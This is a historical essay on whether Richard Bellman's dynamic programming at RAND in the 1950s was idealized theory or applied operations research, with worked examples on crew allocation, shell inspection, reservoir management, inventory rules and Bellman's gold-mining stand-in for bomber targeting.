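# Was dynamic programming in the 1950s idealized theory or applied operations research?

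## The question and the ideas it needs

Dynamic programming is a method for choosing a sequence of decisions by working out the best continuation from every situation that could arise. The American mathematician Richard Bellman developed it from 1949 at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, California, that worked mainly for the United States Air Force. Two common descriptions of his work there are hard to reconcile.

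On one account, Bellman was describing an ideal decision maker, decades before any machine could learn to act like one. RAND described his report *An Introduction to the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1953) as discussing "a mathematical theory devoted to the study of multistage processes". A Cambridge thesis on artificial agents, *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, treats Bellman's equations as the high point of the classical theory of rational decision. On the other account, Bellman was solving Air Force problems in allocation, inventory and control. The historian Judy Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, argues that American military needs prompted the mathematical modelling of allocation and control, and also tied it to what people could compute. Some of Bellman's own titles support this second account.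 *On the Optimal Use of Guided Missiles* (1956), for example, showed how to simplify the calculation of which missiles to send against which targets.

Both accounts are believable partly because of what RAND was. The Army Air Forces set it up just after the Second World War, inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, to keep civilian scientists working on military questions. It became an independent non-profit organization in 1948. The Air Force paid for most of its work until 1962, but RAND liked to present itself as "a university without students", as Hounshell (1997) recounts in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*. One of its main tools was operations research, the use of mathematics to advise an organization on running its operations. The field grew out of British and American military work during the war. In the National Research Council's *Operations Research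 with special reference to nonmilitary research* (1951), a committee of American scientists called it "research with a severely practical goal".

The question also matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. Some of them work on agent foundations, the search for a mathematical theory of agents. Wyeth (2025) notes in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that a common starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's incomputable model of an agent that plans optimally while learning about any computable environment. These researchers also practise unbounded analysis, studying what a program would do with unlimited computing power before asking how to approximate it. One defence of such work is that idealized theories have guided practice before, and dynamic programming looks like an example. Whether it is one depends on what Bellman and his colleagues did in the 1950s.

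### Three units, three activities

A small problem can introduce dynamic programming and its vocabulary. Suppose a manager has three work crews to divide among activities A, B and C, and the return from each activity depends only on how many crews it gets.

| Crews given | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from A | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Return from B | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Return from C | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

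The manager might assign the crews one at a time, sending each where it adds the most earnings. The first crew goes to C, where it earns 6, against 5 at A and 1 at B. The second goes to A for 5, and the third also goes to A, where it adds 3, for a total of 14. Sending one crew to C and two to B would earn 15, because two crews at B earn 9. A manager who considers only one crew at a time misses this because a single crew at B earns only 1.

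Dynamic programming considers the activities one at a time, starting with the last, even if all three actually run at once. When only C remains, every crew left should go to C, so the best totals from C alone are C's row of returns. At B, with two crews left, the manager can send none to B and two to C (0 + 7 = 7), one to each (1 + 6 = 7), or both to B (9 + 0 = 9), so the best total is 9. With three crews left, the best choice is two to B and one to C, for 9 + 6 = 15. All three crews are always available at A, so A needs only one entry. Sending 0, 1, 2 or 3 crews to A gives 0 + 15 = 15, 5 + 9 = 14, 8 + 6 = 14 or 9 + 0 = 9.

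| Crews in hand | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best total from C | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Best total from B and C | 0 | 6 (none to B) | 9 (two to B) | 15 (two to B) |
| Best total from A, B and C | | | | 15 (none to A) |

The solution, read from the bottom of the table up, is to assign no crews to A, two to B, and one to C, for a total of 15.

A *state* is the set of facts about a system at one moment that matter for its future. Here those facts are which activity comes next and how many crews remain. How the manager assigned the earlier crews does not matter here, though it could in other problems. If C's return also depended on how many crews had gone to A, the state would have to include that number as a third fact. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. In the table, it consists of the instructions in brackets and the rule of sending all remaining crews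 to C. The *value function* gives the best total return obtainable from each state, shown in the table as the numbers outside the brackets.

The rows of the table obey an equation. Write r_B(y) for the return from giving y crews to B, and f_B(x) and f_C(x) for the best totals with x crews in hand when B or C comes next. Then

f_B(x) = the largest value, for y from 0 to x, of r_B(y) + f_C(x − y).

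This is a *functional equation*, an equation whose unknown is a function. The manager needs the whole row f_B, not just one number. Bellman called the reasoning behind it the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision is, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that decision leads to.

So far a fixed plan would have worked as well as a policy, but that changes once chance is involved. Suppose that after the manager has dealt with A there is an even chance of losing one of the remaining crews, if any remain. Sending none to A is now worth the average of 15 and 9, which is 12. Sending one is worth 5 plus the average of 9 and 6, which is 12.5. Sending two is worth 8 plus the average of 6 and 0, which is 11, and sending all three is still worth 9. The best first move is now to send one crew instead of none, and the next move depends on whether a crew is lost. If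 two crews are left, both should go to B, and if one is left, it should go to C. A fixed list of assignments can't express that choice, but the middle row of the table already contains it.

The method saves no work on a problem this small. There are only ten ways to divide three crews among three activities, while filling in the table takes fourteen additions. But with thirty crews and ten activities, there are about 212 million ways, and the table takes about 4,000 additions. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), Bellman gave this as the motive for the approach. Bellman wrote that comparing complete sequences of decisions was often impractical because it rested on "a demand for too much information", when all anyone needs is the right decision for the present state.

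### Four questions in one

"Theory or practice" combines at least four questions, and the same piece of work can look practical on one and theoretical on another.

In the summer of 1950 the US Office of Naval Research brought the economists Kenneth Arrow and Jacob Marschak to RAND to study logistics and military inventories. With the mathematician Theodore Harris, they analysed a restocking rule of waiting until supplies fall to a certain level and then ordering enough to bring them up to a certain higher level. The problem had a practical origin, but, as Klein (2007) points out in *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization*, their paper did not solve for the two levels and only suggested numerical methods for finding them.

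The theory's simplifying assumptions are a separate question. The example with the crews assumes that the manager knows every return in advance and, in the version with losses, that the chance of a loss is exactly one half. In the autobiography that Dreyfus excerpts in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman lists similar assumptions in the usual mathematics of control: that one understands cause and effect, knows the objective and how long the process will last, knows what to observe, and can measure it with perfect accuracy. He writes, "In the real world, none of these assumptions are uniformly valid." In chess, by contrast, the rules define the whole game, so a theory of perfect play need not leave anything out. Even so, no computer comes close to searching every line of play.

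Another question is whether anyone acted on the answers, which the amount of calculation does not show. The National Research Council committee described a very brief wartime study which concluded that changing the depth at which anti-submarine bombs exploded would make air attacks on submarines five times as effective. The forces made the change and got the improvement. RAND's first large study of strategic bombing, under the mathematician Edwin Paxson, also began from a military need, and its calculations covered more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs. Hounshell calls it a debacle. The study favoured large numbers of cheap, conventional aircraft, and Air Force officers hated it because almost all of them were pilots who wanted a much more advanced bomber.

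The remaining question is whether people could calculate the answers. Sometimes they could, even without a computer. In work he began in 1940, the French engineer Pierre Massé looked for the best way to release water from hydroelectric reservoirs to save coal. Klein describes him working backwards from the future using graphs, years before RAND had its own computer. But "could not calculate" can mean two different things.

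### Infeasible and incomputable

A problem here means a family of questions of the same form, such as "what is the best division of these crews?" asked for every possible table of returns. A problem is *computable* if a single procedure correctly answers every question in the family and always stops after finitely many steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes being decidable "in principle" this way.

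A calculation is *infeasible* if an algorithm for it exists but needs more time or memory than anyone has. The standard example is perfect chess by exhaustive search. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call this trivial given infinite computing power, though an enormous but finite amount would be enough because the game is finite. Infeasibility depends on the date and the budget, since a faster machine or a better algorithm can make a calculation feasible. For example, the table of 4,000 additions removes the need to go through 212 million divisions.

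A problem is *incomputable* if no algorithm gives the answer, however long it runs. David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the early twentieth century, believed that every mathematical problem was solvable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) recounts how Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that this is not so. The best-known incomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose some program H could always decide this. Then H could be used to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D runs forever if the program would stop, and stops if it would not. When D is given its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop, which is impossible,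 so H cannot exist. This argument does not depend on speed or memory, so no future computer will be able to solve the halting problem.

Leike and Hutter call a quantity *limit computable* if some program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. Some incomputable problems are limit computable, including the halting problem. To guess whether a program halts, a second program can run it, output "never stops" while it is running, and switch to "stops" if it halts. The guess changes at most once and is correct from some point on, but somebody who has watched "never stops" for a year has no general way of knowing whether it will still change.

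A dynamic programming problem is always computable if it has finitely many states, decisions and stages, and its returns and probabilities are exact fractions. The table then has finitely many entries, and each takes a finite number of additions, multiplications and comparisons. That does not mean the computation was feasible in the 1950s. RAND's own computer, the JOHNNIAC, was not fully operational until the first half of 1953. According to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the American society for operations research, the computer's original memory was too unreliable for long computations. RAND installed a better one in early 1955.

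## Inspection, reservoirs and inventories: the forerunners from 1940

The main ideas of dynamic programming came from people with goods to inspect or stocks to manage, before Bellman named the method. Klein reports that Kenneth Arrow, in a 1957 address, traced the explicit use of the principle of optimality to the statistician Abraham Wald and the engineer Pierre Massé. Arrow credited Bellman with being the first to see how general the principle was.

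### Testing one shell at a time

To check a shipment of shells, an inspector has to fire some of them, which uses them up. Inspectors usually fixed the number of tests in advance. During the Second World War, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis were analysts at the Statistical Research Group, a US government unit at Columbia University. According to a lecture co-written by Chase Coleman, a problem they met there led Wald to formulate sequential analysis. Under Wald's method, the inspector decides after every test whether to accept the shipment, reject it or test another item.

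Suppose one shell in ten is a dud in a good shipment, and one in two in a bad shipment. After each test the inspector works out how many times more likely the results so far are from a bad shipment than from a good one. A dud multiplies this ratio by 5 (0.5 divided by 0.1), and a working shell multiplies it by 5/9 (0.5 divided by 0.9). The inspector rejects the shipment if the ratio passes an upper limit, accepts it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise fires another shell. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which is easy to mechanize. In *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing* (2007), Klein describes an adding machine built for the purpose. Mathematicians worked out the limits beforehand, and the inspector only had to enter each result.

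Wald's limits depended on how often the client would tolerate a wrong decision. In the summer of 1948 Arrow and the statisticians David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick put the problem in terms of costs instead. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949), Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick attach one cost to sampling and another to taking the wrong action, and look for the rule with the best balance between them. The state is now a probability, the chance p that the shipment is bad given the results so far. Say that each test costs 5, and that accepting a bad shipment or rejecting a good one costs 100. If V_n(p) is the lowest expected cost with n tests still allowed, then

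V_n(p) = the smallest of 100p (accept), 100(1 − p) (reject) and 5 + the average of V_{n−1} over the two possible results of a test.

Suppose the shipment is equally likely to be good or bad and the inspector may fire at most two shells. Deciding without a test would cost 50 on average. To find the best rule, the inspector first works out when a second shell would be worth firing. If the first was a dud, the chance that the shipment is bad has risen to five in six, and rejecting it costs 16.7 on average. A second test would raise this to 21.7, because the inspector would reject the shipment whatever the result. If the first shell worked, the chance that the shipment is bad has fallen to about 36%. Accepting it then costs 35.7 on average, but firing the second shell and acting on the result costs only 29.3. The best rule is therefore to fire one shell, reject the shipment if the shell is a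 dud, and otherwise fire the second and accept the shipment only if that one works too. The expected cost of this rule, including the tests, is 30.5.

The theory had practical origins but soon became very general. Blackwell and colleagues characterized the best rule under very broad assumptions about the observations and the cost of sampling, but gave explicit solutions only for problems with two actions, random sampling and linear costs. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treated testing and estimation as special cases of one decision problem, which it also interpreted as a game between two players with opposed interests.

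### Massé's reservoirs

Massé was a hydroelectric engineer working in the Pyrenees when France went to war with Germany in September 1939. Coal was very scarce, and power stations had to burn it to generate any electricity the dams did not supply. Releasing water in October saved coal at once, but keeping it until January might save more.

The end of summer was the hardest time for a reservoir manager. According to Klein, about three autumns in four were wet, so keeping the reservoir full risked wasting water when the rain came, but drawing it down risked a shortage if the autumn was dry. The hydrological yearbook for 1940 of the Société Hydrotechnique de France (1940) shows how much river flow could vary. In September 1939 the Durance, in south-eastern France, carried an average of 48 cubic metres of water a second at Mirabeau, against a September average of 105 since 1904. It stayed below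 half its usual monthly flow for the rest of the year.

Massé sketched his method in that yearbook, which did not come out until 1943, and explained it in full in *Application des probabilités en chaîne à l'hydrologie statistique et au jeu des réservoirs* (1944). Since nobody knew how much rain would fall, the reservoir manager needed a policy that set how much water to release for each month and water level.

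Under Massé's rule, the manager should keep releasing water as long as the next unit would save more coal now than it would be expected to save later, and stop when the two savings are equal. In the following made-up example, each further unit saves less than the one before, because the manager shuts down the most wasteful coal plants first.

| Unit of water | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
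| Tons of coal saved if released this month | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Tons expected to be saved later if kept | 8 | 6 | 3 |

A manager with three units should release two and keep one. Releasing the last unit as well would save 4 tons, but keeping it should save 8.

The hard part is finding the bottom row, the expected value of water left in the reservoir. Massé found it by working backwards. Suppose he has the bottom row for the end of a month and wants the value of adding one unit to the three in the reservoir at the start. If no rain falls, the extra unit is the fourth, and the manager does best to keep it, for 6 tons. If the rain brings one unit, the extra unit is the fifth, and the manager does best to release it, for 4 tons. If the two cases are equally likely, the extra unit is worth 5 tons at the start of the month. Repeating the calculation for other water levels gives the bottom row for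 the month before. Massé had to assume a value for the water left at the end of the final month, but that assumption mattered less with each step backwards.

Massé's table therefore lists the value of one more unit of water, whereas the table for the work crews listed the best totals. The two forms carry nearly the same information, since the value of one more unit is the difference between neighbouring totals. In *Résolution de problèmes d'optimisation dynamique par programmation dynamique marginaliste* (1981), Meslier and Sandrin, two engineers at the French state electricity company, derive Massé's recursion from Bellman's equation. They prove that the recursion finds the optimum, provided each further unit of water is worth no more than the one before.

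They also explain how Massé used graphs to handle a reservoir's limits. The vertical axis shows the water level and the horizontal axis shows the value of one more unit of water. One curve gives the value of water left in the reservoir, and another gives the value of water released. The height at which the curves cross is the level to leave at the end of the month. The horizontal position of the crossing is the value of an extra unit at the start of the month, which Massé needed for the next step backwards. If the curves did not cross between empty and full, he extended them along the limits until they did, so the same drawing still gave the right decision. When the reservoir is full and the turbines are at capacity, extra water only spills, so its value is zero.

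Massé also studied the easier problem in which the manager knows all future inflows. *Gestion optimale d'un réservoir en avenir déterminé* (Morel-Seytoux, 1998) summarizes the result that the manager should keep the marginal value of water constant over time as long as the reservoir is neither full nor empty. The manager should keep the reservoir full only while that value is rising.

The uncertain version assumes that the manager knows the probability of each inflow. Massé took these probabilities from colleagues who had found that the logarithms of river flows roughly follow a bell curve, and that one month's flow depends on the previous month's. He knew that the underlying data could be weak. In his article for the Société Hydrotechnique de France, he described a mountain lake whose level gauge stood in a shaft some forty metres from the water, where it gave a different reading, and he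 admitted that engineers often used such figures without questioning them. He also wrote there that industrial applications required his science to be effective and tested its results against facts. He was an engineer in the industry and wrote about decisions its managers had to make every month.

### The two-bin rule

Long before anyone derived the rule, storekeepers kept each part in two bins, drew from the first, and reordered when it was empty. The stock in the second bin had to last until the delivery came. Klein finds the same idea in a speech General H. H. Arnold gave to aircraft manufacturers in 1939. Arnold wanted 3,000 aircraft for operations and another 2,000 in reserve to cover the time the manufacturers would need to get into production.

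Arrow, Harris and Marschak analysed this restocking rule at RAND in *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951). Arrow later called the paper's origins "rather simple" in *The genesis of ‘optimal inventory policy’* (2002), though he added that his memory of the details was unclear and that he seemed to have no records. The Navy, which paid for the work, wanted to spend less on inventories. By one 1953 estimate, its records covered more than three million different items. The three economists reviewed the business literature on stock control before they set up their problem, and regretted learning of Massé's work only after they had finished.

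Their version of the storekeepers' practice is the (s,S) rule: when the stock has fallen to s or less, order enough to bring it up to S, and otherwise order nothing. Let y be the stock at the start of a week and z the stock once any order has arrived. They assume that orders arrive at once, so z equals S if y is at or below s, and equals y if it is not. Placing an order costs K, whatever its size, and holding stock for the week costs c for each unit of z. If demand turns out to be greater than z, the organization pays a penalty A. Write F(x) for the probability that the week's demand is x or less. The expected cost of the week is then

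l(y) = cz + A(1 − F(z)), plus K if the manager orders.

If demand is x, next week begins with a stock of z − x, or with nothing if x is greater than z. Let L(y) be the expected cost of this week and all later weeks together, and let α, a number slightly below 1, discount each later week relative to the one before. Then

L(y) = l(y) + α[∫₀^z L(z − x) dF(x) + L(0)(1 − F(z))].

The integral averages future cost over every demand the stock can meet, and the last term covers the weeks when the stock runs out.

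This equation gives the cost of following the rule for an s and an S that somebody has already chosen. Unlike the functional equation for the work crews, it has no "largest value" or "smallest value" in it, so the manager must search separately for the pair that makes the cost smallest. Arrow and colleagues solved the equation for L with a formula from the theory of equipment renewal and wrote down the conditions that the best s and S must meet, but they left finding the pair to numerical methods they did not specify.

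They did get further in one special case, in which demand has an exponential distribution, so that small demands are the most common and the probability of a demand above x is e^(−x). Suppose a depot uses an average of one crate of spare parts a week. In the long run, its average cost per week is

[K + cS + Ae^(−s) + (c/2)(S² − s²)] / (1 + S − s).

The numerator is the expected cost of one cycle, from one order to the next, and the denominator is the average length of the cycle in weeks. The stock must fall by S − s before the manager reorders, which takes S − s weeks at one crate a week. The demand that triggers the order overshoots by one crate on average. A shortage can occur only in the last week of a cycle, and does so if the overshoot is greater than s, which has probability e^(−s).

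The paper gives the best S for any fixed gap between the two numbers but does not find the best gap. One more step of calculus shows that the best gap, S − s, is √(2K/c), and the best s is ln(A/c) − ln(1 + S − s). Suppose an order costs K = 8, holding a crate for a week costs c = 1, and running out costs A = 100. The best gap is then √16, or 4, and the best s is ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The manager should reorder when three crates or fewer are left, and bring the stock up to seven.

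| Rule | Ordering | Holding | Shortages | Total cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder at 0, up to 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Reorder at 3, up to 5 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 8.7 |
| Reorder at 3, up to 7 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Reorder at 3, up to 11 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 8.9 |
| Reorder at 5, up to 9 | 1.6 | 7.4 | 0.1 | 9.1 |

Waiting until the depot has nothing left costs three times as much as the best rule, with nearly all of the cost coming from shortages. The other rules in the table come within about 15% of the best one, so a storekeeper with a sensible reserve had little to gain from exact numbers in this example. The gap of four crates is also the order size given by an older formula for steady, known demand. Arrow and colleagues credited that formula to R. H. Wilson, formerly of the Bell Telephone Company, and to other writers. Here, uncertain demand adds a reserve of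 three crates but doesn't change the gap.

The paper openly makes considerable simplifications. Delivery takes no time, although the delay before delivery was the reason for keeping a second bin. The penalty is the same whether the depot is short of one crate or fifty. Each unit costs exactly what it is worth to the organization, though the paper concedes that letting the two differ would be more realistic.

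Somebody also has to set a penalty for running out, which is hard for a navy. To show how high that penalty could be, the paper quotes Shakespeare's Richard III offering his kingdom for a horse. It also suggests checking a penalty against the risk of running out that it implies. In a simpler model with a single period and demand that follows a bell curve, a penalty of 100 times the cost of buying and storing one more unit implies accepting a 0.3% chance of running out, and a penalty of ten times that cost implies accepting a 5% chance. An officer who could not name a penalty might still be able to say which of those risks was acceptable.

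The rule also requires the manager to know the probabilities of demand. Researchers had estimated some of these from records, for the Bell Telephone Company and the Navy's medical branch. Arrow and colleagues saw that a manager could do better by revising s and S as new demand figures came in. Each order would then depend on everything observed so far, as in sequential inspection. They stated this problem but did not try to solve it.

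### From storeroom practice to theorem

In 1951 nobody had shown that the best policy must take the two-number form. It might have had several reorder points, or an order size that varied with the stock in some complicated way. According to Klein, three mathematicians at Cornell University, Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz, took up the question with Navy funding in 1952 and 1953. They extended the analysis to other kinds of policy and to demand whose distribution the manager does not know.

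At RAND, Bellman, Irving Glicksberg and Oliver Gross attacked the form of the policy directly in 1955. Klein describes their paper as the first to use a functional equation to find the structure of the best inventory policy. The important change is to put the choice inside the equation. With the costs used above, it becomes

L(y) is the smallest value, over all z at or above y, of cz + A(1 − F(z)) + (K if z is greater than y) + α × the average of L over next week's possible stocks.

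Solving this equation, which does not contain s or S, gives the best z for every y, and one can then check whether the solution follows a two-number rule. Bellman and his colleagues solved several general classes of such problems by guessing a policy and improving it step by step. Some of these problems involved stocks of different items with correlated demands.

In 1960 Herbert Scarf, working at Stanford University under a Navy contract, proved that an (s,S) rule is optimal for a broad class of inventory problems. His proof covered holding and shortage costs proportional to the amounts held or lacking, some more general costs, and deliveries that take time.

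The fixed cost of ordering, K, made the problem difficult. Let G(z) be the expected cost, from this week on, of having z in stock, leaving out the cost of any order placed now. Ordering pays if raising the stock from y to some higher z reduces G by more than K. If the graph of G had several deep dips, it might pay to order with two or four crates in stock but not with three, and no two-number rule could describe that. Scarf defined a property, now called K-convexity, that allows small bumps in G but none big enough to cause this. He then showed that if the costs from next week on have the property, so do the costs from this week on. It follows, by working backwards from the last week, that the (s,S) rule is optimal in every week.

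Practice came before theory in this case, since storekeepers were using the two-bin rule decades before Scarf proved that its form was right. The mathematicians could add a better choice of the two numbers, but somebody had to put their results in a form the services could use. Few officers could have followed the papers the military was paying for. In 1955 Edward Berman and Andrew Clark of RAND wrote a paper for them that compared the models of Arrow's group and Bellman's and set out an inventory policy they considered realistic for a military organization. They put ease of application ahead of elegance and generality.

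Even a perfect rule for one item in one storeroom left out most of what the Air Force had to manage. RAND's researchers concluded that a complex mathematical model of its whole supply system was impossible, so in 1956 they simulated a simplified system in which one depot supplied several bases and demand for spare parts was random. They also turned the idea into a training game called Monopologs. Officers spun a pointer on a paper dial to find out how many parts the bases needed, and then saw how their ordering decisions turned out.

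## Bellman's first problem at RAND: allocating bombers, 1949 to 1951

In 1949 Bellman, a tenured associate professor at Stanford with a growing interest in number theory, spent a second summer at RAND as a consultant. He asked Edwin Paxson, who led the study of strategic bombing, what RAND was interested in. In the autobiography excerpted by Dreyfus, Bellman recalls that Paxson "suggested that I work on multistage decision processes", problems in which each decision changes the situation for the next. That summer he and David Blackwell worked on optimal strategies in games. According to Klein, his favourite was the card game red dog. Two years later, the problem that shaped his method came from plans for atomic war.

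### From one strike to many

In 1950 Paxson described RAND's task as choosing the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in a single opening strike, given fixed amounts of money and fissile material. The Air Force criticized this work, and Klein reports that RAND responded in 1951 by studying repeated strikes instead. Edward Quade, Paxson's assistant, directed a project that compared bomber types and plans for using them over several strikes.

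Quade later recalled that atomic weapons had changed the problem. During the Second World War, air forces sent many bombers with conventional explosives against one target. A single bomber could now destroy the target, but if it flew alone, all the defenders would concentrate on it and it would never get through. The researchers therefore considered sending escorts that looked like bombers but carried no bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission also told them to limit the number of bombs, which they had been treating as free. The researchers gave a bomber credit only if it dropped its bomb right on the target. If the defenders shot it down thirty miles short, the researchers did not count any destruction or fallout there.

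In the summer of 1951 Bellman took a much smaller problem from this work. A planner has one bomber and two targets. Each raid may damage a target, but the planner may also lose the bomber, and with it all the damage it could have done on later raids. The planner has to decide which target to attack first and when to switch targets.

The version Bellman published was about gold. Klein calls it an unclassified euphemism, and the terms match closely.

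| Published problem | Bombing problem |
|---|---|
| A delicate gold-mining machine | A bomber with an atomic bomb |
| Two mines, A and B | Two targets |
| Gold left in a mine | Damage still to be done at a target |
| The machine extracts gold and keeps working | The bomber hits the target and returns |
| The machine breaks and extracts nothing | The defenders shoot the bomber down before it attacks |

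The small problem left out most of Quade's study, including the escorts and the limit on bombs. It assumed that the odds at each target stayed the same from one raid to the next, so the defenders could not learn or run out of ammunition. It also assumed that no bomber hit its target and was then lost on the way home.

### Which mine first?

Mine A holds an amount x of gold and mine B holds y. If the operator uses the machine at A, it has a probability p of extracting a fraction r of the gold there and remaining in working order. Otherwise it extracts nothing and breaks for good. The corresponding numbers at B are q and s. The operator chooses a mine before each use, aiming to extract as much gold as possible, on average, before the machine breaks.

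Let f(x, y) be the expected total under the best policy, starting with a working machine. Then f(x, y) is the larger of

p[rx + f((1 − r)x, y)], for using A first, and

q[sy + f(x, (1 − s)y)], for using B first.

In the first line, the machine survives with probability p. The operator then has rx of gold and faces the same problem with less gold in A. This is a functional equation like the one for the work crews, but the process has no fixed last stage to work back from.

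The best choice comes from comparing two orders, A then B and B then A. Both orders leave the same gold in the ground and the same chance, pq, of a working machine, so everything after the second use is worth the same and drops out of the comparison. The expected gain from the first two uses is

prx + pq·sy for A then B, and

qsy + pq·rx for B then A.

Subtracting one from the other shows that A should come first when prx(1 − q) is greater than qsy(1 − p), or

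prx/(1 − p) > qsy/(1 − q).

Each side is the expected immediate gain at a mine divided by the probability of losing the machine there. The operator should use the mine with the larger ratio.

Comparing neighbouring choices is enough to find the best policy. The operator learns only whether the machine still works, and the choices end when it breaks, so a policy is a list of mines, such as A, A, B, A. Each successful use of a mine lowers that mine's ratio and leaves the other's unchanged. If a lower ratio comes just before a higher one in the list, the two uses must be at different mines, and swapping them raises the expected total. The best list therefore has its ratios in descending order, and the operator produces it by always using the mine with the higher current ratio.

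Bellman's best-known statement of the rule, in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), contains a mistake. The denominators are 1 − r and 1 − s where they should be 1 − p and 1 − q. The RAND typescript has the same formula, so the mistake was not the printer's, and Bellman (1955) repeated it in *Some Aspects of the Theory of Dynamic Programming*. The 1954 paper describes the ratio in words as immediate expected gain over immediate expected loss, but 1 − r is the share of the gold still in the mine after a success, which is not a loss. The correct version was already in a RAND paper by Bellman and Lehman (1953), *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, which derives the rule by exchanging two choices and divides by the probability that the process ends.

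The best first choice can have the smaller expected immediate gain. Suppose A holds 100 units, and each use has a 90% chance of extracting a fifth of what is there. B holds 60 units, and each use has a 60% chance of extracting four-fifths. The expected immediate gain is 18 at A and 28.8 at B. Dividing each gain by the chance of losing the machine, 10% at A and 40% at B, gives ratios of 180 and 72, so the operator should start at A. Each success there lowers A's ratio by a fifth, to 144, 115, 92, 74 and then 59. After five successes it is below 72, and the operator should switch to B.

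| How the operator chooses | First choices, while the machine works | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Larger ratio of gain to chance of loss | Five at A, one at B, seven at A | 77.0 |
| Larger immediate gain | One at B, six at A, one at B | 67.0 |
| Larger ratio as printed in 1954 | Two at B, seven at A, one at B | 54.6 |

The best policy is to have the machine extract most of the gold it can at low risk before exposing it to the higher risk at B. For bombers, this would mean attacking the lightly defended target first, even though a raid on the other target would be expected to do more damage.

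This caution makes sense only if the bomber will fly many more raids. With one raid left, the planner should attack B, which has the larger expected gain, because there are no later raids to protect. Bellman and Lehman show that when the number of uses is limited, the ratio rule gives the right first choice as long as enough uses remain.

### A decision without a value

Bellman was surprised by how much easier it was to find the right action than to calculate its value. The operator needs only two divisions to decide to begin at A. Calculating the 77.0 in the table requires adding up the expected gains from a long series of later uses, each multiplied by the chance that the machine lasts that long. Bellman and Lehman found that f has no simple formula in general. In special cases, such as when a success at either mine leaves the same fraction of its gold, they could describe f as a set of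 straight-line pieces.

Mathematicians normally solved a functional equation by finding the unknown function, but here the useful answer was a rule for acting. In the autobiography that Dreyfus excerpts, Bellman recalled that this intrigued him because "I had never seen this phenomenon before". In the 1955 paper he called an expression for the function f "relatively unimportant" compared with the rule, "which is, after all, what we wanted". The same observation led to approximation in policy space, which starts from a guessed policy and improves it.

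Klein argues that this suited the Air Force, which cared more about how to do the most damage than about exactly how much damage that would be. That is a good reason to see the work as applied. But Bellman also hoped that simple models like this one would reveal a general principle for harder problems, and the gold-mining rule looked like a candidate. He hoped for something comparable to the principle of least action, which physicists use to derive the motion of a system from a single quantity.

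### Where the rule breaks down

Two other mathematicians at RAND, Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro, soon found a case that the rule did not fit. Their 1952 memorandum, *Decision Processes and Functional Equations*, dealt with the general question of when dynamic programming problems have exactly one solution. Klein describes the counterexample as involving three mines. The number of mines can't be the whole difficulty, however, because Bellman and Lehman prove that the exchange argument works for any number of mines, as long as using one doesn't affect the others.

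A made-up example shows what can happen otherwise. Two targets are each worth 100, and a successful raid destroys a target completely. The bomber has an 80% chance of surviving a raid on either target. It can also attack both in one flight, with a 70% chance of destroying both and surviving, and a 30% chance of being lost before it hits anything.

| First choice | Expected immediate gain | Chance of losing the bomber | Ratio |
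|---|---|---|---|
| One target | 80 | 20% | 400 |
| Both targets together | 140 | 30% | 467 |

The ratio rule selects attacking both together, for an expected total of 140, but attacking them one after the other gives 80 + 0.8 × 80 = 144. The exchange argument fails because the combined raid uses up the gains from the separate raids, so the planner cannot swap the order of the combined and separate raids and end up in the same position.

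Bellman, Karlin and Shapiro tried hard to solve the general problem. Bellman compared it to a problem in number theory, in which the solution seemed close but stayed out of reach.

The rule also assumes that value is proportional to the total, so that 100 units of damage are worth exactly twice as much as 50. Bellman and Lehman considered other ways of valuing the total, such as that of a planner who cares most about the first few successes. The best next move can then depend on how much the machine has already extracted, so the state needs a third number alongside x and y. The third number is unnecessary if value grows exponentially with the total, because past gains then multiply the value of every future choice by the same amount and do not affect which is best.

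To make progress on the harder cases, Bellman and Sherman Lehman turned to a version in which time runs continuously. Over any short period, the machine extracts a small amount of gold at a small risk of breaking. The rule for two mines is much as before. The operator should use the mine with the higher ratio of extraction rate to breakdown rate. When the ratios become equal, the operator must divide the machine's time between the mines to keep them equal. If the machine extracts gold at a rate of 10% an hour from A and 30% an hour from B, it should spend three-quarters of its time at A and a quarter at B, so that both mines shrink at the same rate.

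No bomber could follow this policy because, as Klein points out, it means sending fractions of one aircraft to several targets at once and changing the fractions from moment to moment. Bellman and Lehman were themselves reluctant to apply such a policy to the original problem, which required choosing one mine or the other. They treated it mathematically as the limit of switching back and forth over shorter and shorter intervals.

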